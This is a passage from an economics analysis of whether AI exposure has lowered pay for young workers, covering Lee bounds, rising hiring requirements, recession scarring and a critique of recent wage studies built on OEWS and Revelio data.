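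Suppose five young workers in a comparison group earn $48,000, $52,000, $56,000, $60,000 and $64,000, an average of $56,000. An exposed group also started with five similar workers, and the four who still have jobs in the data average $56,000 too. Exposure therefore seems to have had no effect on pay.

But the four should be compared with the four people in the comparison group who are most like them, and nobody knows which of the five to leave out. The share to leave out is

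*p* = (*S*<sub>c</sub> − *S*<sub>e</sub>) / *S*<sub>c</sub>

where *S*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the comparison group with a recorded wage and *S*<sub>e</sub> is the share of the exposed group with one. Here *p* is (1 − 0.8)/1, or one worker in five. The two extreme cases give the limits:

- If the missing worker is the lowest paid, the right comparison is with the top four, who average $58,000. Exposure has lowered pay by $2,000.
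- If the missing worker is the highest paid, the right comparison is with the bottom four, who average $54,000. Exposure has raised pay by $2,000.

The true effect therefore lies between −$2,000 and +$2,000, limits that economists call Lee bounds. Four exposed workers earning $50,000, $54,000, $58,000 and $62,000 could be the top four after a $2,000 cut or the bottom four after a $2,000 raise.

The bounds apply only to people who would have a recorded wage whether or not their occupation was exposed. They also require the exposed and unexposed groups to have been comparable to begin with. A lottery would ensure this, but comparing accountants with cleaners does not. Finally, exposure must affect who has a recorded wage in only one direction, so if it removes some people from the data, it can't also bring in others. A firm would break this last assumption if it stopped hiring ordinary graduates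 but started hiring graduates with AI skills whom it would never have considered before.

The width of the bounds depends much more on the difference in missing wages between the groups than on the total number missing. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but the share was nearly equal in the two groups, so the bounds on the programme's effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. Similarly, the lack of job titles for 30% of ADP workers would matter little if titles were missing equally often in exposed and unexposed work.

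The shortfall of young workers is large. The table shows roughly how far pay could have fallen without changing the average in the data, if the missing workers were all the lowest paid. It assumes that pay follows a bell curve on a log scale. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages.

| Shortfall in recorded workers | Pay varies by 10% | Pay varies by 20% | Pay varies by 30% |
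|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the survey's gap for 2022–24) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% (about the payroll gap after adjusting for education) | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 19% (the payroll shortfall to June 2026) | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

The columns give the standard deviation of pay among young workers. It is probably at least 20%, because the gap between customer service jobs paying $38,000 and other exposed jobs paying $60,000 would produce that much variation by itself. With that much variation, a 19% shortfall in workers could hide the whole 6% fall in the textbook benchmark.

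That is a worst case, which assumes every missing worker would have earned less than every worker who remains. If the missing workers would have been the highest paid instead, the table would be the same with the signs reversed. Their absence probably does hide some fall in pay, since young workers without degrees have left exposed occupations at a higher rate than graduates, and employers with many applicants can hire the strongest. If only part of the shortfall comes from the bottom of the pay range, the hidden fall is much smaller. Looking separately at young new hires and job-stayers doesn't remove the problem, because selection affects those figures too.

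Lee bounds can be too narrow when the one-direction assumption fails. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which a small violation of the assumption makes the bounds exclude the true effect of zero. Relaxing the assumption slightly makes them include zero again. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) reanalyzes the Job Corps data and allows the direction to differ between kinds of people. The basic bounds then become much wider and include zero.

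Exposure may also change which firms young people work for. Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal (2024) show that when firms pay differently and workers end up at different ones, Lee's bounds mix the effect on pay at a given firm with the effect of changing firms. If exposed graduates increasingly join lower-paying companies within the panel, their average pay falls even if no company cuts pay.

### When the comparison group changes too

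Even with complete pay data, comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs would understate the fall in pay if displaced entrants moved into unexposed jobs and lowered pay there too. If pay fell by 5% in exposed jobs and 3% in unexposed ones, the comparison would show a fall of only 2%. If pay fell by 5% in both, it would show no fall.

The payroll figures give a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. Of every 100 young workers in the panel in late 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in other occupations. By June 2026, those numbers were 51 and 47. If both groups had changed at the same rate, they would have been 56 and 42. So at most about five in every 100 young workers moved, which would have raised the number in less exposed occupations from 42 to 47, or by 12%. With Fan's elasticity of 1.34, employers would take on 12% more young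 workers only if their pay fell by about 9%.

This is an upper limit, because employers may have wanted more people in those occupations. Employment growth among older workers gives some idea of how much that demand rose. In the survey data, employment in less exposed occupations grew by 8% for young people and 4% for 30-to-49-year-olds. In the Census records for 21 states, where exposure is ranked by industry instead of occupation, it grew by 9% for young people and 7% for workers aged 35 to 44. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. If the extra growth among young people came from displaced entrants, they would have lowered young people's pay in less exposed jobs by roughly 1% to 3%.

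Comparing the pay of young and older workers in the same less exposed jobs would reveal this effect if employers treated them as different kinds of worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay trends by age, which suggests that the effect is small. But if a shop or care home would hire either a 23-year-old or a 40-year-old for the same job, the newcomers would hold down pay for both, and this comparison would miss the effect too.

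Displaced graduates can raise average pay in the jobs they move to. Someone who expected to become an accountant may instead become a shop's assistant manager, earning more than most of the other staff and making it harder for them to get promoted.

Comparing current pay with past pay doesn't require a group unaffected by AI. No group of job-stayers in the payroll data has lost more than about 2% in real base pay, so a large absolute fall for people who kept their jobs is unlikely. But real pay usually grows over three and a half years, and this comparison can't show how much it would have grown without AI.

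## If the wage stays put, what adjusts instead?

Even workers in the pay data can lose income without a fall in their starting salary. An employer can keep that salary the same but hire someone more skilled for it, pay smaller bonuses or give smaller raises later. All of these make labour cheaper, but only the smaller raises would appear in the base pay of workers who stay in their jobs.

### More skill for the same salary

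Suppose a firm has always paid $50,000 for a junior analyst and hired people straight from college. It now has so many applicants that it can ask for experience, and it hires someone whose skills used to earn $57,000. The salary is the same, but pay for that person's skills has fallen by $7,000, or about 12%. The new hire used to earn 14% more than the job pays, which is below the 20% gap at which the recruiters Bewley interviewed usually turned people away.

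The firm may gain much less than 12%. If the job is still junior work, the new analyst's experience might be worth only an extra $2,000 a year to the firm, even though the analyst has lost $7,000.

The beginner who would have had the job loses too. Suppose the experienced worker's old $57,000 job no longer exists, and the beginner takes a $40,000 job that another employer had struggled to fill.

| | Before | Now | Change |
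|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker's pay | $57,000 | $50,000 | −12% |
| Beginner's pay | $50,000 | $40,000 | −20% |
| Both together | $107,000 | $90,000 | −16% |
| Salary for the analyst post | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |

The two workers have lost 16% of their combined income, and no employer has lowered the wage for any job.

### Hiring requirements after the 2008 recession

Employers asked for more education and experience when workers were plentiful. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, found that these requirements in online job advertisements rose during the Great Recession, and rose more in the states and occupations where more people were available for work. In a draft of the article, which covers 36.2 million advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012, the share that required a bachelor's degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, then fell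 as the labour market recovered.

The researchers also compared advertisements for the same job title, employer and state. For each percentage-point rise in unemployment, the share requiring a degree rose by 0.5 percentage points, as did the share requiring at least four years' experience. A change in the mix of employers or jobs therefore cannot explain these increases.

But high unemployment usually comes with weak demand, so these figures alone can't show that employers were responding to the supply of applicants. The withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan provided a test, because it added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year to the labour force for reasons unrelated to hiring. Veterans tend to go into particular occupations, such as security work and aircraft maintenance, and many return to the state where they were born. Requirements rose more in the combinations of state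 and occupation that received more veterans.

The implied fall in pay for a given level of skill is small on average. Suppose a degree raises pay by 30% and four years' experience raises it by 25%. If salaries stay the same, rising requirements within a job title lower pay for a given level of skill by about 0.3% for each one-point rise in unemployment. That is several times Hazell and Taska's preferred estimate of the fall in posted wages, 0.05%. But a recession that adds five points to unemployment would lower pay for a given level of skill by only about 1.4% in this way. The 12% fall in the example applies only to posts that employers upgraded, and most posts stayed as they were.

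Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, argue instead that requirements rose because the recession pushed firms to reorganise around new technology, which needed more skilled workers. The 2016 working paper version uses 87 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. Advertisements in a hard-hit metropolitan area became about 5 percentage points, or 16%, more likely to state education and experience requirements than those in less affected areas.

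The paper's strongest evidence that employers weren't only taking advantage of a glut of applicants is that the higher requirements outlasted the glut. By 2015, most measures of the local labour market had returned to their old levels, but requirements in the hard-hit areas still exceeded those elsewhere by nearly as much as they had early in the recovery. Among publicly traded firms, those that raised requirements most also invested more in capital. In low-skilled occupations, however, some of the increase faded, which suggests that employers there had been opportunistic.

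The two teams disagree less than this suggests. Modestino and colleagues attribute only 18% to 25% of the increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the larger number of unemployed workers, so new technology could explain much of the rest. Hershbein and Kahn also report in their published article that requirements rose most in routine office occupations, where wages grew relative to other occupations. Higher pay for more demanding work is not a hidden pay cut. If AI is having a similar effect, part of the recent rise in requirements reflects jobs that now need more skill, and employers are paying for that skill.

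### Job advertisements since 2022

The clearest recent increase in experience requirements is in technology jobs. The share of American tech job ads requiring at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42% between the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, according to *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025) from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The share requiring two to four years fell. If three more years of experience normally raise pay by 15%, and salaries didn't change, this shift would lower average pay for a given level of skill by less than 1%.

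Some of that increase probably reflects a change in the jobs employers advertise. Early in 2025, advertisements for senior and managerial tech jobs were 19% below their pre-pandemic level, while those for standard and junior jobs were 34% below. The shift towards senior staff has continued. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that advertisements for senior jobs in all fields rose by almost 15% in the year to May 2026, and that 69.3% of software development advertisements in the first quarter were for senior jobs. Across the whole labour market, about 14% of advertisements were for senior jobs and 46% were for entry-level jobs.

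Employers in general don't seem to be asking for more experience. Maurer (2024), in *Experience and Education Requirements in Job Postings Decline*, cites Indeed figures showing that the share of American job advertisements asking for a specific number of years of experience fell from 40% to 30% between April 2022 and April 2024. Rising requirements are therefore an explanation only for particular occupations. Fortune (2026) reports that "experience creep" is especially strong in technology, where weak hiring gives employers more bargaining power. Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told the magazine that companies may be spending less on staff to pay for their investment in AI, that AI can also do some entry-level work, and that the two effects are hard to separate.

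The consultancy PwC looks at the skills employers ask for instead of years of experience. It counts a job as entry-level if the advertisement asks for no more than two years' experience. In the American entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, 52% of the newly requested skills had previously appeared only in advertisements for experienced staff, compared with 7% in the least exposed jobs. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of advertisements grew 35% for exposed entry-level jobs that had gained many such skills, while it fell 10% for those that had not.

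PwC's method may exaggerate the last contrast. It counts a skill as new to an occupation if entry-level advertisements mentioned it more than ten times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. Because the test uses the number of mentions rather than their share, an occupation with a growing number of advertisements can pass it more easily than one with a shrinking number. PwC also warns that its chart of entry-level advertisements doesn't show that AI caused the trends. Dan Priest, PwC's US chief AI officer, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, that he would be cautious about treating the change as employers using AI as a pretext.

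Experienced people do apply for junior jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in May 2026, 62% of applications started on Indeed by people with six to nine years' experience were for entry-level roles. But many of these people work in occupations with few senior positions, such as teacher's aide and truck driver, so the figure is weak evidence that experienced analysts or programmers do the same.

The payroll data offer a rough check on whether many experienced workers are taking junior jobs in exposed occupations. If many people who used to earn $57,000 were accepting $50,000, starting pay for older recruits in those occupations should have weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it rose a little faster there than elsewhere. The check misses a 25-year-old with three years' experience who takes a job that used to go to a 22-year-old, because both are in the youngest age group.

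### Bonuses, shares, overtime and benefits

Employers can also change the parts of pay they never promised to keep constant. Grigsby and colleagues found that pay including bonuses falls far more often than base pay. But not every fall is an attempt to save money, since a bonus also drops when a worker or a company has a bad year.

Cuts to different parts of pay show up differently in the data. A company can drop its signing bonus or grant fewer shares without changing the advertised salary. If it contributes less to health insurance or a pension, the job is worth less, but base pay and earnings records don't change. Overtime matters most for hourly staff. A customer service worker on $20 an hour who works 40 normal hours and four overtime hours at time and a half earns $920 a week. Without the overtime, the worker earns $800, which is 13% less for 9% fewer hours, while the hourly rate stays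 at $20.

How much an employer can save in this way depends on how large these payments were to begin with:

fall in total pay = share of pay that is variable × percentage cut in that part

To lower total pay by 6%, the textbook benchmark, an employer would have to cut variable pay, such as bonuses, by 30% if it makes up a fifth of total pay, or by 60% if it makes up a tenth. If it makes up only a twentieth, even eliminating it would not be enough. Cutting bonuses could therefore provide the whole reduction in some finance and technology jobs, but not where beginners earn little besides their salary.

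The payroll study's base pay figures can't show whether employers have cut young workers' bonuses or overtime since 2022. Meng and Chen's earnings figures include both, so such cuts could explain part of the relative fall in earnings they estimate for young hires in exposed industries. But that estimate is imprecise, and the records don't separate bonuses and overtime from base pay.

### Slower raises and the cost of a bad start

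Smaller raises make a recruit cheaper even if starting pay doesn't change. Suppose a firm keeps its starting salary at $45,000 but cuts annual raises from 4% to 2%. Over five years it pays each recruit about 3.9% less, and by the fifth year the salary is 7.5% lower than it would have been. The slightly slower pay growth of job-stayers in exposed jobs is consistent with smaller raises, although the slowdown was not limited to beginners.

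Changing employers matters more than raises for most young people. Von Wachter (2020) reports in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* that wages typically rise by about 60% in the first ten years of a career, and that the average person works for seven employers in that time. People who start lower have more ground to make up, and economists have measured how long that takes by following people who graduated in recessions.

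Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, used an American survey to follow white men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, and compared their wages over two decades with the unemployment rate when they left college. Students can delay graduation when jobs are scarce, so Kahn also used each man's year of birth to predict the unemployment rate he would have faced. Men who graduated in a worse economy worked about as much as the others, but they worked in lower-level occupations and earned less throughout the two decades.

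The White House's *Birth date, business cycles, and lifetime income* (2009) cites estimates from an earlier draft that each extra percentage point of national unemployment lowered initial wages by 6% to 7%, and that the loss was still statistically significant 15 years later. Over 20 years, the class of 1982, which graduated at the peak of unemployment, earned nearly $100,000 less in present value than the class of 1988.

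Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, had far more data. They linked Canadian university records to tax-style records of employers and earnings for more than 20 years of male graduates. They then grouped the graduates by region, graduation year and calendar year, and estimated

average log earnings = *α* + *β*<sub>*e*</sub> · *U* + region + graduation year + experience + calendar year

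where *U* is the unemployment rate in the graduates' first region when they left university, and *β*<sub>*e*</sub> is its effect on earnings *e* years later. The other terms remove differences that all graduates of a given region, year or level of experience share. What remains is mostly the difference between people who graduated at the same time in provinces that were doing better or worse than usual.

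In a typical recession, which raised the unemployment rate by five percentage points, graduates initially earned about 9% less. The loss halved within five years and disappeared by the tenth, totaling about 5% of their earnings over that time. Graduates whose college and subject predicted the lowest earnings lost 8%, while those with the highest predicted earnings lost less than 2%.

The Canadian loss is about 1.8% per point of unemployment, much smaller than Kahn's 6% to 7%. The two estimates cover different countries and periods. Kahn's also uses national unemployment, whereas the Canadian method removes any effect of a national slump that is the same in every province. Von Wachter notes that this choice can affect how the estimates compare in size. Across the wider literature, a typical recession lowers entrants' earnings by 10% to 15% at first, and the losses fade after 10 to 15 years.

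These losses can occur even if employers rarely lower the wage for a given job. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that unlucky graduates started at smaller and lower-paying firms, which explained up to 40–50% of their lasting losses. The most advantaged graduates caught up within two to four years, mostly by moving to better firms. The rest of the loss arose within firms, and the researchers conclude that entrants' wages respond more to a slump than those of existing workers, even after accounting for employer quality. That seems to conflict with Hazell and Taska's finding that posted wages are rigid. But a firm's size and average pay don't show which job a graduate does there, so some of this loss may also come from starting in a lower position.

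### Lower income at the same wage

*Cashier or Consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2014) studied Americans who graduated between 1974 and 2011. A large recession lowered the average graduate's earnings by roughly 10% in the first year, but hourly wages by only about 4%. So more than half of the loss came from having no job or too few hours, which wage data alone would not show.

Suppose a graduate would normally start on $50,000, get a 4% raise each year and receive a $3,000 annual bonus. The table shows income over the five years after graduation, and each row adds one change to the row above.

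| Change | Income over five years | Difference from normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $285,800 | |
| Spends six months looking for the job | $255,100 | −11% |
| Also gets no bonus | $241,600 | −15% |
| Also gets 2% raises | $233,100 | −18% |

The starting salary is $50,000 in every row, so data on new hires' base pay would show no change. Data on job-stayers would show only the slower raises, which are the smallest part of the loss.

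### When the cause is not a recession

The recession estimates don't carry over directly to a lasting fall in demand for beginners in certain occupations. People who graduate in a recession recover mainly because the economy does, which lets them move to the better firms that weren't hiring when they left college. If employers have permanently replaced junior analysts with AI, those openings won't come back, and the loss could last longer than ten years. Moving to another region helps college graduates recover from a local slump, as von Wachter reports, but it would help much less if their occupation were shrinking everywhere.

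Graduates have few good alternatives in a recession, but if demand falls only in exposed occupations, other employers are still hiring. A new graduate who would be nearly as well paid in another field loses little, but people who have already trained for one occupation lose the most. The closest precedent may be the MBA graduates and PhD economists in von Wachter's review who entered the market in bad years. The MBAs were less likely to go into investment banking and the economists were less likely to get academic jobs, and the difference was permanent. It is unclear whether this was because they had built up skills for a different career or because employers saw their first job as a bad sign.

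A lasting decline would also be harder to measure. The recession studies compare people who graduated into a weak job market with people who graduated into a stronger one, a few years earlier or later or in another region. If demand stays low, later graduates will face the same weak market, leaving only those who graduated before 2022 for comparison. Students can also choose other subjects, so the people who later enter exposed occupations may differ from those who entered before. Comparing their pay would then mix the effect of a bad start with the effect of a change in who chose the work.

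## Why do some studies find that wages in AI-exposed work have fallen?

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) estimate in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* that highly exposed American occupations now pay 5% to 11% less than they would if their pay had kept pace with that of barely exposed ones. They find no clear fall in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse in payroll records, where young people's employment fell behind but base pay hardly did.

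### Comparing pay within industries and firms

Azar and colleagues study six sectors with a lot of office work: information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services. They use the same exposure score as the payroll study, which runs from 0 to 1, and ask whether pay after ChatGPT's release grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores.

Their official data come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports employment and median hourly pay for each occupation in each industry. The researchers follow 3,092 combinations, such as accountants in insurance, and estimate

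log real pay = combination + industry in that year + *β* · *A* · *P* + *θ* · *R* · *P*

where *A* is the exposure score, *P* is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before, and *R* is the share of the occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT. The first term removes lasting pay differences between combinations. The second removes anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, such as higher interest rates. What remains in *β* is the difference in pay growth between more and less exposed occupations in the same industry, such as an insurer's accountants and its cleaners.

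The other half of the study uses data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements. It follows about 1.7 million groups up to June 2026, each consisting of one occupation at one firm in one metropolitan area. The equation is similar, but it controls for anything that affected a whole firm or metropolitan area in a given year.

The researchers express the results as the difference in pay between an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure and one at the 10th:

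difference in pay = 100 · (*e*<sup>*β* · *g*</sup> − 1) percent

where *e* is Euler's number and *g* is the gap between the two exposure scores. Their figures imply a gap of about 0.6 in the OEWS sample and 0.43 in the Revelio sample. In the table, the average for advertised pay assumes a gap of 0.43.

| Measure of real pay | Average since 2023 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay, OEWS | −4.6% | −4.9% (2025) |
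| Advertised pay, Revelio | about −4.4% | −8.7% (2026) |
| Starting pay, Revelio | −5.8% | −10.8% (2026) |
| Starting pay, junior positions | −4.2% | −7.5% (2026) |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | −2.5% | −3.2% (2026) |
| Starting pay, senior positions | −1.8%, not statistically significant | −1.8%, not statistically significant (2026) |

The two sources differ by more than they appear to in the table, because the OEWS figures cover a wider gap in AI exposure than the Revelio figures do. Scaled to the Revelio gap, OEWS wages would have fallen 3.5% in 2025, while Revelio starting pay fell 7.7%.

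In both sources, pay in more and less exposed occupations followed similar paths between 2018 and 2022, so the pay gap does not look like the continuation of an older trend. In the payroll records, however, employment in exposed occupations began falling behind employment in less exposed ones in 2020, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT.

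The lack of a detectable fall in employment is weak evidence that jobs were unaffected. The central OEWS estimate is that employment fell about 11% between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, with a margin of error from a 28% fall to a 10% rise. If the central estimates are right, an 11% fall in jobs and a 4.6% fall in pay imply a supply elasticity of a little over 2, which is what an ordinary fall in demand would produce. The study therefore can't establish that employers have cut pay instead of jobs.

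### Late signals in the official data

A fall in pay should show up slowly in OEWS data. OEWS covers existing positions, while job advertisements and starting pay respond sooner, according to *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), a summary from IESE, the business school where two of the researchers work. If a fifth of an occupation's workers are new and start on 10% less, the occupation's average pay drops by only 2%.

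The survey's design adds a further delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data every May and November, and each set of estimates combines three years of answers from six rounds. It updates the older answers using broader wage trends, which would largely miss a fall in one narrow occupation. Only one of the six rounds behind the May 2023 figures came after ChatGPT's release, compared with three for the 2024 figures and five for 2025. If pay in exposed work had dropped 6% immediately after the release, the published figures would show a fall of roughly 1% in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

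The estimates show wages falling by about 2% in 2023, 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025, which does not follow that path. Half of the answers behind the 2024 figure came from before ChatGPT, so pay in the newer answers would have to be about 13% lower to produce it. That is about three times the 4% fall that Revelio shows for starting pay in 2024, and starting pay should fall first. The 2024 figure has a wide margin of error, from about 3% to 10%, but even a 3% fall would require a fall of over 6% in the newer answers, so some of the measured fall probably has another cause.

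One possible cause is the way Azar and colleagues weight the data. Highly exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, so the researchers give more weight to combinations whose exposure is unusual for their type of work. They multiply each combination's 2022 employment by

*f*(*A*) / *f*(*A* | *X*)

where *f*(*A*) measures how common its exposure score is overall and *f*(*A* | *X*) how common it is among combinations with similar remote work, broad occupation and industry. Suppose 20% of all combinations are highly exposed, but 80% of those in computing and only 2% of those in building maintenance. A highly exposed computing job gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A highly exposed maintenance job gets 0.2/0.02, or 10, which is 40 times as much. A few unusual occupations can therefore have a large influence on the result.

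Without this reweighting, *β* shrinks from −0.078 to −0.021, and the estimated fall in pay shrinks from 4.6% to about 1.3%. With a different formula for the weights, *β* is −0.116, a fall of almost 7%. Grouping occupations more broadly roughly halves the original *β*, to −0.041. The estimate is negative every time, but its size varies too much to tell from the official data whether the fall is trivial or substantial.

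The margins of error may also be too narrow. The researchers calculate them as if each broad industry provided independent evidence, but exposure to AI varies by occupation. Accountants in insurance and accountants in banking probably share a pay trend, so together they provide less evidence than two unrelated occupations would.

### Estimated pay and advertised pay

The starting salaries in Revelio's data are partly estimates. The company collects some actual salaries from job advertisements, employers' applications to hire foreign workers on visas, and websites where people report their own pay. For other positions, a statistical model predicts the salary from the job title, rank, employer, location, length of service and year. If a firm has too few known salaries, the model uses salaries from similar firms.

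A predicted salary can't show that a particular firm kept its starting pay unchanged while similar firms lowered theirs, or that a particular recruit was unusually good. Average Revelio pay has a correlation of 0.81 with OEWS pay across occupations and industries, but this shows only that Revelio's estimates distinguish higher-paying jobs from lower-paying ones, not that they track changes in pay correctly.

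The pay that employers state in their advertisements fell too, so the result does not depend entirely on the model. Stated pay is observed directly, and the estimate compares the same occupation at the same firm in the same area over time. The fall is also consistent with Hazell and Taska's finding that employers seldom lower a posted wage. A relative fall of 8.7% over three and a half years could happen without any cuts if raises in exposed jobs were about 2.5 percentage points a year smaller than elsewhere.

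Average advertised pay can also change because a law changes which salaries firms advertise. California and Washington began to require salary ranges in most job advertisements in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Firms that had advertised only some of their salaries then had to advertise the rest, which could have raised or lowered the average. Azar and colleagues partly address this by removing everything that affected an occupation in a given metropolitan area in a given year, which would include the effect of such a law. This makes the estimated fall in starting pay larger, but they don't report the same adjustment for advertised pay.

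Changes in the sex, race, education and years of experience of new hires seem to explain little of the fall in starting pay. Adjusting for them moves *β* only from −0.140 to −0.132. But these adjustments leave out the rank of the position, which seems to matter a good deal. By 2026, starting pay was down 10.8% overall, but only 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level ones and 1.8% for senior ones. The overall fall can be larger than the fall at every rank only if the mix of ranks changed.

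Junior positions made up 51% of new positions, mid-level 31% and senior 18%. Weighted by those shares, the falls at the three ranks average about 5%, less than half the overall fall of 10.8%. The rest could come from a shift towards lower ranks. Senior positions pay almost three times as much as junior ones in these data, so moving six of every 100 new positions from senior to junior would be enough to explain it. The gap could also come from differences between the samples, since the separate estimates leave out top executives and require a new position at the given rank. Either way, 5% is a better guide than 10.8% to how much less employers pay for the same kind of position.

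The ranks come from job titles, so a junior can be any age. Starting pay fell for juniors aged 22 to 30, in their thirties and over 40, with the largest estimated fall among those over 40. Among mid-level workers, the fall was concentrated in those aged 40 or under.

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), a firm-level study that the German science news service idw distributed, is an earlier draft of the same work and also uses Revelio's American data, so it is not independent confirmation. It compares firms by the jobs their staff did before ChatGPT. Average starting pay fell 4.5% at the more exposed firms and 7.7% at the most exposed, relative to the least exposed fifth.

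The results by seniority differ between drafts. In the December 2025 draft, starting pay had fallen 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level workers, while senior pay held steady or rose. The abstract of a June version (Tinbergen Institute, 2026) instead reports declines for junior and senior workers. The August draft again shows a fall for mid-level workers, but a much smaller one. Only the fall for juniors appears in all three, so it deserves the most confidence.

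The 2025 draft also found that exposed firms filled junior and mid-level positions with fewer graduates. Dominski and colleagues, however, found that the share of graduates in exposed occupations rose in the Current Population Survey. They could both be right, since the draft measures new positions at firms and the survey covers everyone in an occupation, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about using online profiles to study recruits.

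Some of the evidence links the fall to AI use. Starting pay fell more in groups where at least one worker's profile listed generative AI skills (*β* of −0.172) than in groups where none did (−0.065). People who listed such skills started on 8% or 9% more than comparable colleagues. But firms that attract people with AI skills may differ in other ways, and Azar and colleagues don't treat these results as effects of AI.

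### Fewer offers from other employers

An employer who pays less risks losing staff to rivals, but that risk is lower when rivals are hiring less. Azar and colleagues argue that the risk has fallen in AI-exposed work. The share of workers who moved straight from one employer to another each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th. That is 28.8% of the earlier average, equivalent to a drop from about ten workers in every 100 to about seven. Moves into lasting non-employment did not clearly change. The researchers conclude that workers' outside options have worsened even though most still have their jobs.

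They also tested whether workers had become less likely to leave when pay is low. A firm that expects high turnover may raise pay to prevent it, which would distort the comparison, so they predicted each firm's pay for one half of occupations from how generously it paid the other half. On average, 1% higher pay went with about 2.3% fewer departures. After ChatGPT's release, departures responded less to pay, and the change was largest in the most exposed occupations.

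In a standard model, an employer that understands this pays

*w* = *v* / (1 + 1/*ε*)

where *v* is the value of what the worker produces and *ε* is the percentage of its workforce that the firm would eventually lose if it paid 1% less. Azar and colleagues take *ε* to be twice the response of departures, since lower pay also makes recruiting harder. If *ε* is 10, a worker who produces $66,000 earns $60,000. If *ε* falls to 6, the same worker earns about $56,600.

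The researchers emphasise that the gap between *v* and *w*, as a share of the wage, grew by 75% for the most exposed fifth of occupations and by only 38% for the least exposed. But the gap for the most exposed started much smaller, so its larger percentage increase has less effect on pay. The table shows how far pay would fall, given these gaps, if workers still produced the same value.

| Average exposure of the fifth | Gap before ChatGPT, as a share of pay | Gap afterwards | Implied fall in pay |
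|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 26.7% | 36.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 37.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.57 | 21.9% | 34.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.65 | 18.9% | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.84 | 9.7% | 17.0% | 6.2% |

By this calculation, pay should have fallen least in the most exposed occupations, and so risen relative to pay in other occupations. The researchers present their gaps as an illustration, and their model leaves out bargaining and fairness. Still, the extra wage-setting power they calculate can't by itself explain why pay in exposed occupations fell behind. A fall in what employers are willing to pay for exposed work would explain it more easily, and would also reduce the number of outside offers.

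Departures fell at every rank and age, but pay fell clearly only at the lower ranks, which doesn't fully fit the explanation either. Junior workers' departures responded less to pay than those of other ranks, which would make them the most vulnerable to low pay offers, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the difference between ranks.

Workers may also stay in their jobs because they are worried. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people with AI could discourage workers from asking for more money or risking a new job. Employers would then have more room to hold down pay, even if rivals were hiring as much as before. Counts of job moves don't show whether workers are staying out of worry or because they have fewer offers.

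The payroll records support part of the argument. Young people left AI-exposed jobs less often after 2022, and pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed work for people of all ages who stayed in their jobs. Having fewer good jobs to move to would slow pay growth in this way, because employers would have less need to match outside offers. But this explains smaller raises for existing staff better than it explains lower pay for beginners, who have no job to leave.

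### Other studies of falling pay

The investment firm Apollo reports an effect of similar size. According to Axios, economists Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok compared 11 occupations that use AI heavily, including computer programmers and customer service representatives, with less exposed ones. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in the 11 occupations, with larger losses among the lower paid and no significant effect on employment. Apollo (2026) has the advantage of measuring exposure by actual use of AI rather than by scores of what AI could do.

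But 11 occupations is a small sample, and the comparison group has done well for separate reasons. Axios notes that data-centre construction has raised demand for electricians and builders, which would widen the gap even if programmers' pay had grown normally. The study also uses Labor Department wage data, so it may partly repeat the OEWS result. Davis compared 205 occupations and found no relation between exposure and wage growth.

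In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Beijing neighbourhoods using 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They also found a fall in pay. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell about 14% for each standard deviation of a neighbourhood's 2018 exposure to AI. They suggest this happened because AI made skilled work easier and graduates kept crowding into the areas with those jobs.

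This is weak evidence about AI. Average advertised pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the Chinese government was tightening its rules on technology companies. The researchers adjust for those rules, the pandemic and the property slump, but the estimated effect for 2024 alone is smaller than for 2023 and no longer statistically significant.

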